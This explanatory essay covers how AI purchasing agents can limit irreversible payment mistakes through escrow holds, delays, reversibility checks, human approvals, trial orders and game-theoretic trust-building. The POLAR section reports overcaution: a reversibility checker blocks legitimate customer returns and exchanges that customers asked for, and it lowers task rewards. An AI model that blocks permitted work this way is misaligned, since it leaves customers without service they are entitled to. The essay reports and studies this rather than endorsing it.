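A hold lets the two companies go ahead with a deal while they can still cancel the payment. The buyer's money is set aside, the seller delivers, and then the seller collects ("captures") the money or it goes back to the buyer. Card payments have worked this way for decades. An ordinary x402 payment has no such stage, because the transfer is final as soon as the blockchain records it.

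In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose a way to add holds to stablecoin payments between agents. Their August draft builds on an escrow contract that Coinbase and Shopify published, and adds rules for coordinating it with the seller's order system. All three work at XDC AI, which would operate the first version and collect the fees. They have not yet measured how well the protocol works.

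Under the draft, the fish order would go roughly like this:

1. The restaurant's agent asks for the price of "40". The supplier's system reserves 40 crates and sends a signed offer that states the price of $3,600, the deadlines and the refund terms.
2. The agent signs an authorization for exactly that offer, and $3,600 moves from the restaurant's wallet into the escrow contract.
3. The supplier ships the crates and its system reports the shipment.
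4. The operator captures the money, so the contract pays the supplier $3,600 minus the fee.
5. If the supplier can't ship, the operator cancels the hold and the restaurant gets everything back. If the operator does nothing, the restaurant can reclaim the money itself after a deadline.

The reservation of the fish and the hold on the money are timed by separate clocks, so the supplier could ship the fish just as the restaurant takes its money back. To prevent this, the draft sets three deadlines. If the crates are reserved until noon, the restaurant must be able to start reclaiming its money no later than 11:59:30, which allows for clocks that differ by 30 seconds. Capturing the payment can take almost five minutes, so the supplier must commit to the order by about 11:55. If it misses that deadline, it may not ship, even though it still has the fish. If a capture arrives too late, the operator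 has to pay the supplier.

The hold gives the restaurant two more chances to notice its mistake. Its agent sees a price of $3,600 before it signs, and its manager may see the money leave the wallet before the fish leaves the cold store. But the restaurant can't cancel the hold on its own before the deadline. It has to ask the supplier to cancel the order, and the supplier may already have started cutting the fish because it knows the money has been set aside.

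After the capture, the contract can still process refunds, by default for at least 30 days. But the supplier's rules set the amount, which could be zero for fish its staff have already cut. The buyer can also challenge a payment for a short time, such as 24 hours, if the records don't match the order. Here they would match, because the supplier's agent offered 40 crates and shipped 40.

For work such as a freelance design, the draft instead releases the money only when the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter decides. If the fish order worked this way, the restaurant would see the 40 crates arrive before the supplier was paid. But the restaurant could also reject good fish, and the supplier would have to take back fish it might no longer be able to sell.

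The fee also matters for a business with thin margins. The operator in the draft's example charges 1.5%. On a correct $360 fish order, that is $5.40, or 30% of the supplier's $18 profit.

### Delays built into smart contracts

A smart contract can also wait for a fixed time before it pays. For example, the supplier's contract could hold the restaurant's $3,600 for 24 hours after the courier reports the delivery. The restaurant would then need a way to stop the payment. If it could do so for any reason, it could keep the fish and the money. If it needed the supplier's agreement, it would be asking for a refund as before, though the supplier could not have spent the money yet. A delay therefore works best with an arbiter who can decide quickly. The DAO's waiting period helped its investors only because Ethereum's users could move the ether.

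Developers also use delays to limit their own powers. In the first planned version of the Agentic Settlement Protocol, two of three key holders must agree to most kinds of pause, which then begin 24 hours later. Customers get a warning before anyone can freeze payments, but a faulty contract can keep paying out in the meantime. A pause with a day's notice would have come far too late for MakerDAO's auctions. Mohammadkhani and colleagues let the key holders stop new deposits at once if a stablecoin loses its fixed value. No pause can stop buyers from reclaiming money after the deadline.

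### What a hold costs the seller

A hold shifts risk from the buyer to the seller. Suppose the restaurant reserves four crates at $90 each and can cancel for free, and the market price is equally likely to rise or fall by $10 before the hold ends. If the price falls to $80, the restaurant cancels and buys its fish elsewhere. The supplier then has to sell the crates for $80 each and is $40 worse off. If the price rises to $100, the restaurant keeps its deal and the supplier still receives only $90 a crate. The hold costs the supplier $20 on average, which is more than its $18 profit.

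Few people would cancel an order of fish to save $40, but an agent can check the price every minute and cancel whenever it finds a better one. Sellers who now offer free cancellation because customers rarely use it may find that agents use it constantly.

The supplier could charge $20 for every hold. Neither company would gain or lose on average, but a restaurant that only wants protection against mistakes would be paying for a chance to bet on fish prices. A cancellation fee of $10 a crate would work better. It removes any gain from cancelling when the price falls by $10, and a restaurant that ordered 36 crates too many could cancel them for $360 instead of losing $3,240. The fee also gives the restaurant's developer a reason to specify the unit "kg". The supplier could be asked to waive part of the fee if it accepted an order ten times larger than usual without checking, since it could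 have prevented the mistake with a phone call.

A shorter hold also costs the supplier less. If prices move at random, the typical change grows with the square root of the time. With a typical change of $10 over a day, the same hold would cost the supplier about $10 for six hours and about $4 for one hour. An hour is enough for a manager to look at an unusual order, if the manager notices it.

The cost of cancelling an order for goods that spoil depends on when it is cancelled. Whole fish in a cold store loses little value in an hour, but space on a truck that leaves at six is worthless once the truck has gone. The supplier can keep the cost down by starting with the steps it can undo. It could set the 40 crates aside immediately and start cutting only when the restaurant can no longer cancel. Customers would get their fish a little later, and on most days the delay would not prevent any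 loss.

Some prices move too fast for a hold to make sense. No seller would have held the price of ether for free during the crash of March 2020. The Agentic Settlement Protocol needs a safety margin of nearly five minutes, so it can't hold money for goods that a seller can reserve only for a shorter time. Buyers have to pay for those goods at once, so their protection has to come before the payment, for example from a limit on the price or the total.

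Even asking for a price can tie up stock, because the draft reserves goods before the buyer signs. An agent that asks each of ten suppliers for a price on 40 crates would take 400 crates off the market to buy 40. The draft reduces this problem by making offers expire quickly, after 15 minutes in its sample message.

Finally, a refund needs someone with money to pay it. Under the draft, refunds come first from the seller's account, then from money held back from its earlier sales, and last from a pool that the operator funds. To protect the pool, the operator limits how much it could owe on behalf of each seller. Agents could get around a simple limit by making requests at the same time. If a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit and 100 agents each request a $1,000 offer, a system that checks each request separately would approve them all and put $190,000 at risk. Mohammadkhani and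 colleagues therefore count each offer against the limit as soon as the operator issues it.

### Looking for a way back before acting

Holds need the cooperation of a payment system, but an agent's developer can also check whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a program that does this for each action that would change something. It works through a handwritten list of what undoes what:

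- An exact undo, such as cancelling an order that has not shipped, gets a score of up to 1.
- An undo that leaves a loss, such as a cancellation fee, gets a lower score.
- An action with no undo gets 0.

A series of actions gets the lowest score among its steps, and the program blocks any series that scores below 0.8. If the restaurant's agent placed a cancellable order and paid for it in stablecoins, the series would score 0 and the program would block it.

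Kang and colleagues tested the program on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six fairly small AI models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. An agent's reward, between 0 and 1, measured how well it completed its tasks. With the program, the average reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The clearest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, but the strongest airline agent's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

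At the shop, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The program often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it rated as irreversible. Customers may have asked for these actions, and they often use a return to fix an earlier mistake.

The airline gains may have come from the weaker agents doing less, rather than from the search for an undo. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues left only exact undos on the list. The airline had none, so the program refused almost every change, and the average reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full list. The study also doesn't show how much harm the program prevented, because nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

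A more basic limit is that checking whether an action can be undone doesn't show whether it is a mistake. The program would block a correct stablecoin payment of $360 as well as a mistaken one of $3,600, because neither can be reversed. It can show a developer which actions deserve a closer look, but finding the mistake requires a separate check.

### How often a person would have to approve

Actions are often held until a person approves them. The session check built by Waghmare and Sufi would have asked for approval 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.57 times per run. The agent completed its task in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of the 770 would have gone through without an interruption. Asking only about the most serious actions would have interrupted people less but missed most of the attacks.

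| When the agent must ask | Questions per harmless run | Successful harmless runs with no question | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 0.90 | 41% | 9 |
| Before anything except reading | 1.57 | 15% | 18 |
| Session check | 1.57 | 15% | 29 |

A company whose agents do 1,000 such tasks a day would need to answer about 1,570 questions. At a minute each, that is about 26 hours of work a day. The question count comes from recordings of a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody answered the questions. If a person had refused one, the agent might have stopped without asking any more.

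The recordings also can't show whether people would have answered well. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions in one morning may well approve the next one without reading it. The restaurant can avoid most of this by having its agent ask only about payments that are large or unusual for that supplier. A manager who gets one question a month, with "$3,600, usual order $360" at the top, is much more likely to think before approving.

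### Trial orders

If a misunderstanding shows up only when the agent acts, the restaurant can start with an action too small to hurt much. Its agent could order one kilogram from a new supplier as "1", expecting a $9 bill. The supplier's agent would send one 10-kilogram crate and charge $90. The restaurant would lose at most $81 to find a fault that later cost it $3,240.

A trial order reveals only faults that also affect small orders. If the supplier read quantities up to 50 as kilograms and larger ones as crates, every order would go smoothly until the restaurant ordered more than 50. A dishonest seller can also fill ten small orders correctly so that it can later take payment for a large one and not deliver it. The restaurant therefore needs to consider what the seller would gain by cheating at each stage, as well as what the agent has learned.

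### Why irreversible cooperation grows gradually

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied how two parties can build up cooperation when neither can take back what it has given. Their examples include countries that destroy weapons and fishing fleets that scrap boats. In their model, each player can raise its level of cooperation or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Cooperation benefits the other player but leaves the player who gives it worse off, so each would prefer that only the other cooperated.

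In one of their examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other player's level minus half the square of its own. The players' combined payoff is highest when both choose a level of 1, which gives each player 0.5 per period. Each player values a payoff in the next period at 0.8 of the same payoff now, so 0.5 in every period is worth 2.5 in total.

Suppose both promise to go straight to 1, but one stays at 0. In an ordinary repeated game, the other can return to 0 in the next period. The cheat then receives 1 once and nothing afterwards, which is worse than the 2.5 from keeping the promise, so neither gains by cheating. If nobody can withdraw cooperation, the cheat receives 1 in every period, which is worth 5, so cheating is better than keeping the promise.

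The only remaining punishment is to stop increasing cooperation, so players must always have a further increase to look forward to. Lockwood and Thomas prove that in the best arrangement in which both players act alike, cooperation either never starts or rises in every period without reaching its limit. In the example, it starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and is about 0.69 in the tenth period. Its limit is 0.8, below the ideal level of 1.

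The limit is 0.8 because the players value each period 0.8 times as much as the one before. A player who skips a small increase avoids the loss from it immediately, but the other player's matching increases stop only from the next period. Near the ideal level, the gain from an extra unit of cooperation is barely larger than the loss, so this delay is enough to make cheating worthwhile. More patient players get closer to 1, but they always stop short of it as long as payoffs change smoothly.

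The result changes if each unit of cooperation affects both players' payoffs by constant amounts up to the ideal level. If a unit lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1, players who value the next period at 0.8 of this one start at 0.375 and rise towards the full level of 1. If they value it at 0.5 or less, they never cooperate.

The model closely fits two companies that exchange confidential information, because each can stop sharing more but can't take back what it has already shared. It fits the fish trade less well, because the restaurant can stop ordering at any time and the supplier can stop delivering, even though the restaurant can't get back money it has spent.

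The model also leaves out misunderstandings. Its players move gradually because a large step would tempt the other side to cheat, and their first step is the largest. Its reasoning therefore doesn't support a rule such as doubling the order after every success, but it does suggest that a company should avoid a final step so large that the counterparty has nothing left to gain by behaving well.

### When forgiveness can repair a mistake

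Forgiveness is a familiar remedy for misunderstandings in ordinary repeated games. In a strategy called tit for tat, a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. If one of two such players fails to cooperate by mistake, the other retaliates, and they keep retaliating in turn.

Suppose each player receives 3 points when both cooperate, while a player who refuses a cooperating partner gets 5 and the partner gets nothing. During the feud, the pair earns 5 points per round instead of 6. If each player forgives a refusal a third of the time, the feud ends after two retaliations on average, and the pair loses about 3 points in total, including the point lost in the original mistake. Forgiving too readily gives the other player a reason to cheat, but occasional forgiveness works well because a lost round matters little and many more follow.

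The restaurant and the supplier can deal with small errors in the same way. If the supplier overcharges by $90 one week, it can take $90 off later bills. If it gave up its whole $18 profit on each weekly order, the restaurant would have its money back in five weeks. Repaying $3,240 this way would take 180 weeks, almost three and a half years, and the restaurant may not last that long.

The more orders there are still to come, the more they can repair. If there is a 5% chance each week that the restaurant and the supplier stop trading, they can expect about 19 more orders, worth $342 in profit to the supplier. The restaurant can't count on the supplier to give up more than that to keep its business, so it could cap each irreversible payment at a few hundred dollars and raise the cap if the two companies begin to trade more. An agent that pays a seller it will never deal with again has no later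 orders to rely on, so it should pay no more than its owner can afford to lose.
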